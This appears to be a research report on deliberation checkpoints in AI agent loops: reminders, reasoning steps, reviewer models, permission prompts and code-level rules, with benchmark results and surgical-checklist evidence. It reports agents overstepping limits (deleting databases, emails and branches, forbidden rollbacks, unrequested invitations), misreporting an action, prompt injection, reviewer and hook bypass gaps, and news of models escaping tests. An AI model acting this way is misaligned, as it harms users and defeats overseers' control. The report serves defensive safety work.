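# Do forced deliberation checkpoints make AI agents more reliably safe?

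## What a checkpoint in an agent loop is

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software. A chatbot can only answer a question about old files with text, while an agent can list, open and delete them. People use agents to write code, serve customers and manage databases, and they usually include rules with the task, such as leaving the live database alone or asking before spending money. Such a rule is a constraint, whether it comes from the user, the company that operates the agent or the model's developer. Agents sometimes break constraints. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an assistant from the coding company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

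One remedy is a deliberation checkpoint, or checkpoint for short, which is a step that the agent must complete before an action runs. It can range from a line of text that repeats the rule to a person who has to click "approve". Whether checkpoints make agents follow constraints more reliably, and how much they reduce useful work, depends a good deal on how they are built.

### The loop and where a checkpoint sits

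*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the agent loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software around the model, called the harness, combines the user's request, the standing instructions and a description of the available tools into one text, the context, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command. If it requests a command, the harness runs it, appends the output to the context and sends everything back to the model. The loop repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool.

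Anthropic's engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that a programmer asked to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a body of code. Programmers open one for each feature or fix and often forget to delete it afterwards. Some branches exist only on the programmer's own machine (local branches), and others are on a server that the whole team uses (remote branches). The agent listed the remote branches, built a text pattern to pick out the old ones and issued a delete command, though the user may have meant only the local branches.

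In the loop this takes two passes. On the first, the model asks for a list of branches and the harness supplies it. On the second, the model asks for the deletion. The deletion is a write, an action that changes something outside the model, and a checkpoint belongs just before it:

```
context = rules + tool descriptions + "clean up old branches"

repeat:
    action = model(context)
    if action is a final message: stop

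    verdict, reason = checkpoint(action, context)    # the inserted step

    if verdict is "allow":
        result = run(action)
    else:
        result = "blocked: " + reason

    context = context + action + result
```

The model only produces text that names a command, which the harness then either runs on the server or refuses. The session continues after a refusal. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the refusal goes back to the model as the result of the tool call, and Claude typically then tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

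The context grows with every pass, and a model can read only a limited amount at once. Harnesses therefore use compaction, which replaces a long context with a shorter summary so that work can continue. Anthropic warns that compaction may lose specific instructions from early in a conversation. For example, if a programmer typed "don't touch the remote branches" at the start of a long session, the model may no longer be able to read that instruction later, even though the programmer is still relying on it.

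### Five parts

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for writing checkpoints. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and an enforcement. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The trigger is any money transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the enforcement is to ask the user. This report divides a checkpoint into five parts, because a checkpoint can fail at any of them: what triggers it, what information it receives, who or what deliberates, what the verdict is, and what enforces the verdict.

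The trigger has to cover every action that could cause the same harm. A check that looks for `git branch -D`, which deletes local branches, misses `git push --delete`, which deletes remote ones. Anthropic documents a similar gap in hooks, which are pieces of code that developers attach to points in the loop. A hook on Claude Code's file-editing tools can protect a file of passwords, but it does not run when the agent changes the same file with a shell command.

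The information available at a checkpoint may be only the command, or it may also include the user's request, the agent's explanation and the date of the last change on each branch. More information is not always better. For example, the reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode never receives the agent's explanations, so that a persuasive one cannot lead it to a bad decision.

The deliberator may be the agent itself, another model, a person, or a few lines of code, though the code only compares a command with a list. Anthropic's guide to hooks describes an ordinary script, a single call to a model, and an experimental version in which a model inspects files and runs commands before it answers.

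A hook can allow the call, deny it, pass it to the user, defer it, or rewrite it, for instance by redirecting a file into a safe folder. If several hooks return different decisions, Claude Code applies the strictest one.

Enforcement is the mechanism that makes the agent follow the check's verdict. If the harness won't run a delete until the check has passed, the checkpoint is a forcing function, a design feature that makes it impossible to continue until a required step is done. But if the verdict is only text in the context, the agent can read "do not delete" and delete anyway. Even when the check is enforced in code, a call may get past it if the check crashes. By default, Anthropic's software treats a crashed hook as having raised no objection and applies the normal permission rules, though developers can have it block the call instead.

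### Seven forms, and which ones an agent can skip

| Form | In the branch example | Who or what judges | Can the agent skip it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | The harness adds "never delete remote branches" to the context | The agent | It cannot stop the text arriving, but it can disregard it |
| Written reasoning step | The agent writes out what the deletion will affect | The agent | Yes, if only an instruction asks for it |
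| Self-check | The agent judges whether its own command fits the request | The agent | Yes, unless the harness demands an answer and acts on it |
| Evidence-gathering check | The agent looks up who last worked on each branch | The agent or code, with new facts | Yes, unless the harness withholds the delete until the lookup has run |
| Reviewer model | A separate model call rules on the command | Another model | No |
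| Permission prompt | The user approves or rejects this one command | A person | No |
| Rule in code | The harness rejects every remote deletion | Fixed code | No |

Each "no" holds only for actions that the trigger catches. The rows differ in where the step is implemented. A step written as an instruction in the context happens only if the model chooses to carry it out, while a step in the harness happens every time. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025), a test of simulated customer-service agents, includes both kinds. If the agent tries to charge a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile, the booking software returns an error. But the airline's baggage allowances appear only in the policy document, so the agent has to enter the correct number of paid bags on its own.

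The middle rows can move from one side to the other. For example, if a harness refuses any delete command without a written justification, the agent can't skip writing one. But the agent can still write a justification that gives no real reason, and a harness that only checks that the field contains text will accept it.

### Why a pause does nothing by itself

Stopping helps people somewhat even if nothing else happens. In *Give me a break!*, Albulescu, Macsinga and colleagues (2022) pooled 22 samples with 2,335 participants and found that breaks of a few minutes reduced fatigue and raised vigour, each by about a third of a standard deviation. *Individual Determinants of Rest-Break Behavior in Occupational Settings* describes a randomised study in which surgeons who took several short breaks during a three-hour operation reported less fatigue afterwards than those who worked straight through.

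A model does not think between calls. Bolin explains that Codex re-sends the conversation with each request, and the server keeps no memory of the last one. If the harness waits ten minutes and then sends the same context, the same model computes essentially the same probabilities for its next words. The reply may differ, since software usually draws the words at random from those probabilities, but the chance of a bad delete is the same as before the wait. Any benefit from a checkpoint has to come from extra computation, new information or a different judge.

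Extra computation can help even when the added text is meaningless. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) made models answer 907 fairly easy competition maths problems with no written working. Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% right, and 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 were inserted after the problem. Inserting 300 words of dummy Latin instead worked equally well. According to the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, the model computes something at every token (a word or piece of a word) it reads, and the answer can draw on those results. Filler placed before the problem would be useless, because no token has access to the text that comes after it.

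The effect is real but inconsistent. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler, and in Greenblatt's arithmetic test Gemini 3 Pro fell from 53% to 32% with it. Written reasoning helps far more. With 12,000 tokens to reason in, Opus 4.5 solved about 91% of the competition problems. Those are math problems, though. An agent that deletes the wrong branches may have reasoned well from a wrong idea of what the user wanted, and then more reasoning over the same context may not help much. It might help more to give the agent a list of who last worked on each branch, or to have it ask the user which branches they meant.

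### Four causes of harm

How much a checkpoint can help also depends on why the agent was about to cause harm. Anthropic distinguishes four causes, any of which could explain the deleted branches.

- **Overeager action.** The agent understands that the user wants a tidy repository and goes further than the user would approve, removing remote branches because they look stale.
- **Honest mistake.** The agent takes a colleague's branch for one of its own.
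- **Instructions planted in content.** A file in the repository contains a line, written by an attacker, that tells agents to delete the release branch. This is known as prompt injection.
- **A model pursuing its own goal.** The agent deletes a branch because that serves an aim nobody gave it.

An evidence-gathering check is well suited to honest mistakes, because the agent can find the fact it was missing. It helps less with overeager action, where the agent may have correctly identified whose branch it is and be wrong only about what the user permitted. A self-check is weaker against planted instructions because the agent judges its command with the attacker's text still in its context. An agent with its own goal has no reason to judge itself honestly, so only a different judge or a rule in code offers much protection. Anthropic points out that blocking the action works whatever the cause,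 provided that something recognises the action as dangerous.

When the company published this list, it wrote that it did not currently see models pursuing their own goals in practice. More serious incidents have since come to light. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) reported the company's disclosure at the end of July, a week after OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (August 2026) reported on a British evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions online. An overeager agent and one with its own goal can issue the same command, so an unauthorised action does not by itself reveal its cause. But designing a checkpoint only for well-meaning agents now looks risky.

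### What "more reliably safe" means

In this report, "more reliably safe" means fewer violations across repeated runs without an unacceptable loss of completed work. The second condition is needed because an agent that refuses every request breaks no rules. A checkpoint's miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. For example, a checkpoint that stops nine out of ten dangerous deletions has a miss rate of 10%. If its false-alarm rate is 5%, it will also cause about five needless interruptions in a session of 100 harmless commands.

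Repeated runs matter because agents are inconsistent. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task, with deliberate randomness turned off where the model allowed it, and found that agents that could solve a task often did not do so consistently. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k to measure this consistency. It is the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time, which has a 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 chance, or about 42%, of succeeding three times in a row. The older metric, pass@k, gives higher scores because it is the probability of at least one success in k attempts, and it rises with k while pass^k falls.

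An average success rate can hide large differences between tasks. In *τ-bench*'s retail tasks, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, succeeded about 61% of the time on a single attempt, but on all eight attempts at the same task less than 25% of the time. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, the second figure would have been about 2%, so GPT-4o succeeded reliably on some tasks and rarely on others. Violations can also cluster in a few situations, and a checkpoint used only in those situations would add much less overhead than one on every action.

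Estimates of pass^k from small samples can mislead badly. If c of n recorded runs of a task succeeded, the standard estimate is the number of ways to pick k runs from the c successes divided by the number of ways to pick k from all n. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the case of eight successes in ten runs, where the estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. Nine successes would have made it 20%, and ten would have made it 100%. The estimate is sound on average over many tasks, but for a single task with ten runs it is close to noise.

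For safety, a run succeeds only if it contains no violations, which a correct end result does not guarantee. Yao and colleagues grade mainly by the final state of the database, and note that an agent can pass even if it processed a return without the explicit customer confirmation that the policy requires. Rabanser and colleagues instead had a language model check the full record of each run for violations, so their results depend on that model's judgement. They found markedly fewer violations among the newest models. They left safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the remaining 1% can still have a high average.

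Suppose the branch-cleaning agent respects its constraints in 90% of runs and finishes 95% of its tasks. It has a 43% chance of respecting them in all eight of eight runs. A checkpoint that raises the 90% to 99% raises that chance to 92%. If the checkpoint also lowers the share of finished tasks to 90%, most teams would probably accept it for deleting remote branches, which colleagues may still need, but not for deleting temporary files.

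## Reminders and checklists that bring a rule back into view

A reminder is the simplest checkpoint. It adds no new judge and no new facts about the world, so it mainly helps an agent that had the rule and lost track of it. This happens either because the rule is still in the context but a long stretch of other conversation separates it from the current action, or because compaction dropped the rule.

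### A rule that is still in the context

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, tested whether agents overlook a safety rule when it appeared much earlier in the conversation. In one of their 103 scenarios, a user asks an agent to back up a data file and then delete it. After 84 harmless messages on unrelated topics, the user asks the agent to resume the task and delete the file. This last request has two versions, only one of which repeats the backup rule. If the agent does the job safely with the rule repeated and unsafely without it, the researchers count a GHOST event (Governance Hazard from Overlooked Safety Constraints across Turns).

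OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did this in 11.5% of the matched pairs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 17%. Across seven models, the rate ranged from 6.8% to 27.8% and was highest for Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. The intervening chat was only about 6,000 tokens long, and the rule was still in the context.

GPT-5.5 finished the task unsafely in 12.4% of runs when the history was long and the rule was not repeated. The rate was 1% when the rule was repeated after a long history, and also 1% when the history was short and the rule was not repeated. Leaving out the backup the second time could mean that the user has dropped the requirement, but the short-history runs used the same ambiguous wording, so the distance from the rule seems to matter more.

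AI agents may stop following prohibitions sooner than instructions to do something. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026), the worst-affected model, Mistral Large 3, obeyed "do not" rules 73% of the time at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. It obeyed the "do" rules throughout. Some of those required a visible item in every reply, such as a status line, so each reply gave the model another example to copy. Obeying a prohibition usually gives it no such example. Not every model in the study showed this decline.

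### What compaction drops

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing command-line programs from scratch. The first message told the agents not to copy the original, not to use the internet, and to write their own implementation. At each compaction, the summary prompt included an instruction to keep constraints, but the first summary still left out about one of the three rules on average, and the tenth left out about two. Each summary drew on the previous one, so a rule could not return once it was left out.

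Models differed a lot. Claude Opus 4.6 lost about half a rule per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex lost 2.7 of the three.

The same researchers identified 269 user constraints in 44 real coding sessions. The next summary kept 81% of them. It dropped only 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 36.8% of the instructions about what not to do or touch. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task. An agent can also work out what it was building from its own files, but an instruction like "don't touch the payments folder" may exist only in the conversation.

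A team that tracks only finished work would miss this loss. For the two models with the largest context windows and enough compactions to judge, task scores barely changed when the harness compacted earlier and more often.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found much heavier losses, with summarisers keeping only 17% of rules on average. The team mostly used smaller open models to write the summaries, and planted rules in long histories. Many of these histories were stitched together from separate conversations, which probably made them harder to summarise than one coherent session. But with constraints that occurred naturally in software projects, no summariser kept more than 28.6%. The figure for any particular agent could be anywhere in this range, so a developer would have to measure it.

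### What agents do without the rule

Wang and colleagues tested how often losing a rule changes an agent's behavior by re-creating a reported incident in which an agent deleted a user's emails. They asked an agent to suggest deletions from an inbox and told it not to act until the user said so. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. After compaction, when given a neutral prompt such as "continue", it deleted emails in 30 sessions. It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary included the rule and 28 of the 75 where it did not.

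Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, tested this more systematically. Their simulated workplaces vary whether the agent is under time pressure, whether its context still contains the constraints, and whether a tool for the forbidden action is available. The agent always has a permitted way to proceed. In 1,200 runs over six kinds of task, agents with access to the forbidden tool took the forbidden action in 55% of runs when the constraints were missing and 9.3% when they were intact. Time pressure had a smaller effect, raising the rate from 49% to 61% when the constraints were missing and the tool was available.

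The researchers then moved to ten new domains, such as refunds, database operations and credential rotation, with time pressure on, constraints missing and the forbidden tool within reach. Five models ran each domain five times and went out of control in 62% of the 250 runs, by which the researchers mean an unauthorised action with a real effect in the simulation. The best model did so in 30% of its runs and the worst in 92%. Then they repeated all 250 runs with the constraints restored and everything else the same. The rate fell to zero. (Zero in 250 is still compatible with a true rate of about 1%.)

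Compaction alone did no harm. In four of the domains, agents working from a summary that kept the constraints also had no violations in 100 runs, compared with a violation rate of 87% when the summary omitted them.

The researchers removed the constraints on purpose, though, so the 62% measures what happens after a constraint is lost, not how often compaction loses one. Their summaries could also change the task. In one case, the operator asks the agent to inspect a failed deployment and prepare a rollback plan, but forbids it to execute the rollback. The shortened context gives the objective as recovering the production service and adds that a direct rollback target is available. An agent that reads this and performs the rollback is roughly following the instructions in its context. "Out of control" is accurate from the operator's side, but the agent had no way of knowing that the rollback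 was forbidden, which is also why restoring the text works so well here.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) had real models write the summaries. Seven models never broke the rule while it was in full view, but broke it in 30% of runs after compaction. With no rule, they took the forbidden action in 47% of runs, since many of these actions were ordinary helpful ones, like emailing an outside lawyer. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for local policies, such as a $100 spending limit, and by 6 points for general safety norms, such as not exposing secret keys. Models learn the general norms in training, but they have to be told a company's spending limit.

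Chen also swapped summaries between models. An agent running on GLM-5.1 broke local policies in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summary and in 53% when it worked from one written by DeepSeek's model. Each group had only 15 runs, so these percentages are imprecise. Still, a test of the acting model alone could easily miss a weakness in the model that writes the summaries.

### Which reminder, and when

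The obvious fix is to keep compaction from removing rules. Chen re-inserted the rule after each summary, which added about 47 tokens, and violations went back to zero. Compliance did not decline at all for rules in the system message, the block of standing instructions that many harnesses preserve. But a rule that the user types halfway through a session isn't in the system message, so it must first be detected. Wang and colleagues used a small model that reads only the user's messages, lists any lasting constraints, and attaches the list to each summary. It caught over 90% of them, and compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. However, they measured compliance mainly with two-option questions, which a model can get half right by guessing and which don't test whether an agent would act on its answer.

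What the reminder contains makes a large difference. Shen and colleagues compared several methods on Qwen3.5-4B, their weakest model on this measure, always with a long history and an unrepeated rule:

| Method | Tasks completed safely | GHOST events |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 47.0% | 27.8% |
| General reminder to follow earlier requirements | 50.5% | 23.3% |
| Keyword search that fetches three earlier messages | 57.5% | 14.0% |
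| The specific rule, restored | 76.3% | 3.7% |
| Audit in code before the action, no reminder | 77.1% | 1.7% |
| Restored rule and audit together | 81.2% | 1.9% |

The general reminder told the agent to recover and follow every requirement that still applied. The agent still had to find the right requirement among dozens of messages, which is the hard part and the one it had just failed at. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) found a weaker version of the same pattern in long conversations where models play a character. Repeating the full character description worked modestly better than prompting the model to reflect on it, though the paper calls that advantage tentative.

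The timing of a reminder probably matters too. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, a coding agent whose harness injects a short message just before the decision it concerns, such as a reminder to run the tests after an edit. Its developers found that the agent complied noticeably more often when the message came in the user's role than in the system's role, but they report no rates, so this is more a practical tip than a finding. Some of the reminders repeat only a limited number of times before the harness accepts the agent's choice, so these are not forcing functions.

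Restating a rule doesn't guarantee that the agent obeys it. In the inbox experiment, repeating the instruction after compaction cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13 out of 100. The compaction summary may explain the remaining deletions. In the session that the researchers reproduce, the summary had redefined the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, so a reminder there would have had to outweigh a task description that already called for deletion. Some models also break rules they know, a separate problem that a later section covers.

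### An argument for auditing the action as well

The last row of the table is STAR-Guard, the two-layer defence that Shen and colleagues propose. The first layer is a reminder. A model checks each user message for a lasting safety rule and, if it finds one, stores what the rule covers, what triggers it and what it requires. When a later request matches a stored rule, the harness adds the rule to that request. The second layer is ordinary code that inspects each action before it runs. If the agent tries to delete the data file and no successful backup of that file is on record, the code makes the backup, checks again, and only then allows the deletion. If the rule is a flat prohibition, the code blocks the action.

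On GPT-5.5, the two layers together cut GHOST events from 11.5% to zero and raised the share of tasks completed safely from 76% to 94%. On Qwen3.5-4B, the audit alone produced nearly all of the safety improvement, and adding the reminder mostly increased the number of finished tasks.

Shen and colleagues justify the second layer with an argument about accumulated risk. Consider only the moments when the agent could break the rule, which they call safety-critical opportunities. Suppose that at each one, given that nothing has gone wrong so far, the chance of a violation is at least ε. Then the chance of staying safe through n opportunities is at most (1 − ε)^n, and the chance of at least one violation is at least

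1 − (1 − ε)^n

If ε is 1%, the chance of at least one violation is 63% after 100 opportunities and 95% after 300. A reminder that reduces ε to 0.1% lowers the chance after 100 opportunities to about 10%, but it reaches 63% after 1,000. The reminder therefore delays the first violation. An audit that reliably blocks the action reduces ε to zero for whatever it covers.

The argument is correct only if the risk at each opportunity stays above some fixed positive level, or at least shrinks slowly enough that the individual risks add up without limit. If the risk halved each time, from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8 and so on, the agent would have about a 29% chance of never breaking the rule. The experiments don't settle which case applies to real agents, because each scenario tests a single resumed task rather than a long series. Also, n counts opportunities to break the rule rather than turns, so 1,000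 turns spent reading documentation, with no chance to delete anything, don't add to n.

The test also suits the defence. Every rule in the main benchmark requires one action before another, such as backing up before deleting, and code can check that easily. A rule like "don't send the client anything embarrassing" would be much harder to turn into a check on tool calls.

### When nobody stated a rule

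A reminder can bring a rule back into view only if there is a rule to begin with. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, built 648 tasks in which an agent can finish the job within its authority but also finds a useful shortcut beyond it. In one, a user asks for a poll to schedule a planning meeting. The agent should share the link, close the poll after four votes and report the winning time, which takes only three tool calls. But the scheduling software also returns status fields, one of which contains a recommendation to send a calendar invitation. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the task, then sent out invitations and saved a summary, neither of which the user had asked for. It reported both actions, apparently without seeing a problem.

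In these tasks, each overstep comes from following a suggestion returned by an earlier, compliant call. Following the suggestion looks like finishing the job properly. Among 13 models, those that completed more than 90% of the tasks overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. This was avoidable, since for 86% of tasks at least one run succeeded without overstepping.

A reminder would help little here because there is no earlier statement of the rule for a harness to repeat. A human reviewer checked 20 of the tasks and found no explicit prohibition in any of their instructions. The boundary comes from what the benchmark's designers consider professional norms, and some of their judgements are debatable. For example, the user with the poll had also asked for follow-up that "feels appropriate" for the team, and some people would be glad of a calendar invitation. An agent could reasonably ask the user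 whether to send one.

The most common overstep was collecting data that the task didn't need, such as private customer records, and it happened mostly in the first half of a run. A reminder that appears only before writes would come too late, because the agent would already have read the records. Heavier scaffolding didn't solve the problem either. When Cao and colleagues made one model plan first and then execute, its rate of overstepping fell from 61% to 8%, but among the runs that stayed within bounds, the share that completed the task fell from 94% to 23%.

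### Checklists in operating theatres, intensive care and cockpits

Surgeons and pilots use checklists because they sometimes forget things they know well. The best-known evidence is the 2009 study by Haynes and colleagues of the World Health Organization's surgical checklist. *Systematic review of safety checklists for use by medical care teams* reports that the share of patients with major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0% after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced the 19-item list. *Surgical checklists* puts the reduction in deaths at 47%. The list takes only a few minutes to read aloud, and hospitals around the world adopted it.

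In 2014, Urbach and colleagues studied the surgical checklist's introduction across Ontario. According to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, they compared 109,341 patients from before the checklist with 106,360 from after it. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* reports that deaths fell by only 8.5%, which was not statistically significant. With more than 200,000 patients, the study would have clearly shown an effect as large as the one in the first study.

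Study design explains some of this. Haynes and colleagues compared each hospital with itself at an earlier time, so anything else that improved in the meantime, including the behaviour of staff who knew that researchers were watching, makes the checklist look more effective. Weak designs are common in this field. Of the 13 studies in the review that gives the Ontario figures, five were before-and-after comparisons, eight followed groups of patients over time, and none was a randomised trial. But the Ontario study was also a before-and-after comparison, so design can't fully explain why the two disagree.

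Some hospitals also had more room to improve than others. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, reports that complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5% in the Philippines and from 12.4% to 8.0% in England, where the change in deaths could have been due to chance. Part of the larger fall may be a return to normal after an unusually bad period. The same review describes a study of 45,591 patients in 28 European countries that found no clear relationship between checklist use and mortality within individual countries.

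The explanation that matters most for AI agents is that many teams don't actually complete the checklist. In a 2012 audit at a children's hospital, Levy and colleagues watched 142 operations whose records showed full compliance with the items due before the first incision. No team had completed every item, and the average was four of 13. Ontario required its hospitals to report checklist use publicly, which gives people a reason to tick the boxes even if no one has stopped to check.

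Low compliance would explain why a good checklist had little effect, but it can also be used to excuse one that doesn't work. The obvious test is to compare patients whose teams used the list properly with patients whose teams didn't. A Brazilian heart surgery unit found 62% lower mortality with its checklist. But the study was retrospective, and teams may skip the list in the emergencies where patients are most likely to die. A checklist probably helps where people use it seriously and were missing steps before. The 47% figure is probably too high for most hospitals.

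Dismukes and Berman observed 60 airline flights from the cockpit for NASA and recorded 194 deviations in the use of checklists. Sometimes a pilot gave the standard reply to an item without looking at the instrument it referred to. After hundreds of flights with a switch in the right position, saying "set" becomes a habit. Agents can also produce the right words without the right action. In one run that Ying and colleagues describe, the agent reported that it was holding back a software release, then published it on the next turn.

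The Keystone project in Michigan had more convincing results, but it used more than a checklist. Pronovost and colleagues reported in 2006 that 103 intensive care units adopted five practices for catheters in large veins, such as washing hands and cleaning the skin with chlorhexidine. The median rate fell from 2.7 bloodstream infections per 1,000 catheter-days to zero within three months, and the average fell from 7.7 to 1.4 over about a year and a half. The project had no control group, so other improvements may have contributed. The units also put all the supplies on one cart, received regular figures on their infections, and allowed nurses to stop a doctor who skipped a step. A nurse with that authority is closer to STAR-Guard's audit than to its reminder, because she watches what the doctor does and can interrupt.

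### When a reminder should help

A reminder is worth adding when an agent follows a stated rule while it is in view, but a long history or a summary has since come between the rule and the action. A developer can easily test for this by running the same task with the rule far back and with the rule repeated just before the action, as Shen and colleagues did. If repeating the rule stops the violations, the agent had lost the rule; if violations remain, more repetition is unlikely to fix them. Local prohibitions deserve priority because models can't guess them and summaries often drop them.

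In the branch-cleaning example, when the agent proposes a deletion, the harness should repeat the programmer's own words about the remote branches rather than a general request to be careful. This may well prevent the mistake, but it won't help if the programmer never mentioned remote branches or if the agent wrongly believes that a branch is local. If losing the branches would be serious, a separate check should also inspect the command itself.

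## Written reasoning before an action, prompted or trained

A reminder repeats a rule to an agent, but the agent still has to work out that the rule applies to the command it is about to issue. Suppose the branch-cleaning agent has "don't touch the remote branches" in its context, along with a list of names such as `origin/old-login`. To obey the rule, it has to infer that `origin/` marks a branch on the server. A written reasoning step gives it a chance to make that inference before it acts. The step adds computation on the same context, without new facts or a second judge.

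### A tool that only records a thought

In March 2025, Anthropic published results for a "think" tool. The model calls it with some text as input, and the harness only records the text. Anthropic meant it for long chains of tool calls, where important information often arrives partway through. Claude already had extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it begins its response, but that reasoning came too early to take account of what later tool calls returned.

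Anthropic tested the tool with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on *τ-bench*, the simulated customer-service test. In the retail tasks, the success rate for single attempts rose from 0.783 to 0.812. In the airline tasks, which have a more complicated policy, it rose from 0.370 to 0.570 when the prompt also included worked examples of how to reason about a customer's request. Without the examples, the model did better with the tool than without it, and about as well as with extended thinking, but its success rate was well below 0.570. The gains remained when the model had to succeed five times in a row.

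The 20-point gain in the airline comparison comes from adding both the tool and the examples. Anthropic tested the agent with no tool, with extended thinking, with the tool alone, and with the tool plus the examples. It did not test the examples without the tool, so they may account for much of the gain. Since *τ-bench* grades mainly the end result, the gain could also reflect fewer missed steps as well as fewer broken rules. Even with both additions, the agent scored 0.570, which means it still failed 43% of its tasks.

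More importantly for checkpoints, the model chose when to use the tool, so the experiment tested an optional step rather than a forced one. Anthropic presents this as an advantage, since the tool changes nothing unless Claude decides to call it. But an agent that is confident and wrong may be the least likely to stop and write something down. A note on Anthropic's article now recommends extended thinking instead of the tool in most cases, because that feature has since improved.

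### Forced, optional and absent reasoning

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) directly compared required and optional self-questioning, though on an artificial task. It adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, the agent either waited or ate. Some agents had to use a tool for asking themselves questions, up to three per step, while others could ignore it.

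Across 84,540 runs with eight models, most of them small or old, agents ate early 17.6% of the time. Requiring the tool had a very small effect. It raised the odds of eating at any given step by about 10%, which would increase the share of agents that ate at the first step from about 6.2% to 6.8%. Telling the agent to play a child rather than an adult multiplied the odds by more than eight.

Forced questioning changed the reasons agents gave for eating but did not make them more patient. Agents that ate were somewhat more likely to cite costs and benefits (36.1% with questioning, 32.6% without) and less likely to cite a craving (35.6% with, 39.4% without), so their explanations sounded more considered.

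This experiment provides only limited evidence. The instructions allowed the agent to eat at any time, so an agent that ate gave up a reward but broke no rule. Every agent also had the tool, so the experiment can't show whether self-questioning is better than none. Still, the results don't support the idea that the step works because it is forced.

*Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes a group of cooperating agents that solved 57.50% of ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles, within two tries. When the researchers removed the think tool from one of the agents, leaving it with no reasoning step, the figure fell to 51.75% and the cost fell by 32%. The group kept most of its advantage over a single model call with step-by-step reasoning, which solved only 30%. Dividing the work and running code to check the answers contributed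 more than the think tool did.

The puzzle experiment doesn't separate the effect of the reasoning's content from the effect of the extra computation used to write it. Filler tokens, the meaningless text described earlier, show that extra computation alone can affect performance. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) extends this finding to models with downloadable weights. On a simple addition task, a DeepSeek model's accuracy rose from 54% to about 72% when researchers inserted 100 to 500 dots, numbers or letters between the question and the answer. Scrambling the numbers or letters reduced that gain by about ten percentage points.

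Kimi K2.5 wrote its own filler in 71% of attempts when the researchers told it not to reason in words and showed it examples that contained filler. On those attempts, its accuracy on systems of equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% with 25 counting tokens.

None of these experiments tested whether filler helps a model obey a constraint. It might help an agent that needs another step of computation to recognize that `origin/old-login` is remote, but it seems less likely to help one that misunderstood the request. Filler would also make a bad deletion harder to investigate, because a person reading the log would find only a row of dots.

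### More thinking about the same facts

The amount of reasoning also matters. *Sanzaru* (2026) tests agents in a game about a bomb, in which they hold different information and have to communicate. Qwen-3.8-Flash played 216 episodes in each of three settings. It succeeded in 20.4% of episodes with thinking off, 30.6% with thinking capped at 4,096 tokens, and 59.7% with no cap.

But the capped version also took more wrong actions, which ended 109 episodes, compared with 97 when thinking was off. Episodes that ran out of time fell from 75 to 41. Among episodes that ended in either success or a wrong action, the share ending in a wrong action fell from 69% to 62%. The agent's decisions were slightly better, but it reached a decision in so many more episodes that its total mistakes rose. With no cap, only 87 episodes failed for any reason, so wrong actions must have fallen below 97.

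A developer who adds a short reasoning step could easily see the higher success rate and miss the extra mistakes. That may be a good trade in a game, but when an agent is deleting a team's branches, a wrong action does harm that running out of time usually doesn't.

More thinking may also help very little if the agent has misunderstood what counts as success. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, 2026) gave agents 200 reports of bugs that someone had already fixed. The right response was to leave the program alone, apart from its tests and documentation. Five recent models made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases.

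When the researchers raised GPT-5.4 mini's thinking effort from low to extra high, the share of programs it left alone rose from 61.5% to 65.8%. The margin of error was about seven points either way. In the main experiment, the same model left 60.5% alone with what appears to be the same effort and prompt, so repeating the test changed the result about as much as the extra thinking did.

Changing the instruction had a much larger effect:

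| Instruction to the agent | GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone | Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report only | 60.5% | 65.0% |
| Edit the code to fix the bug | 36.5% | 56.5% |
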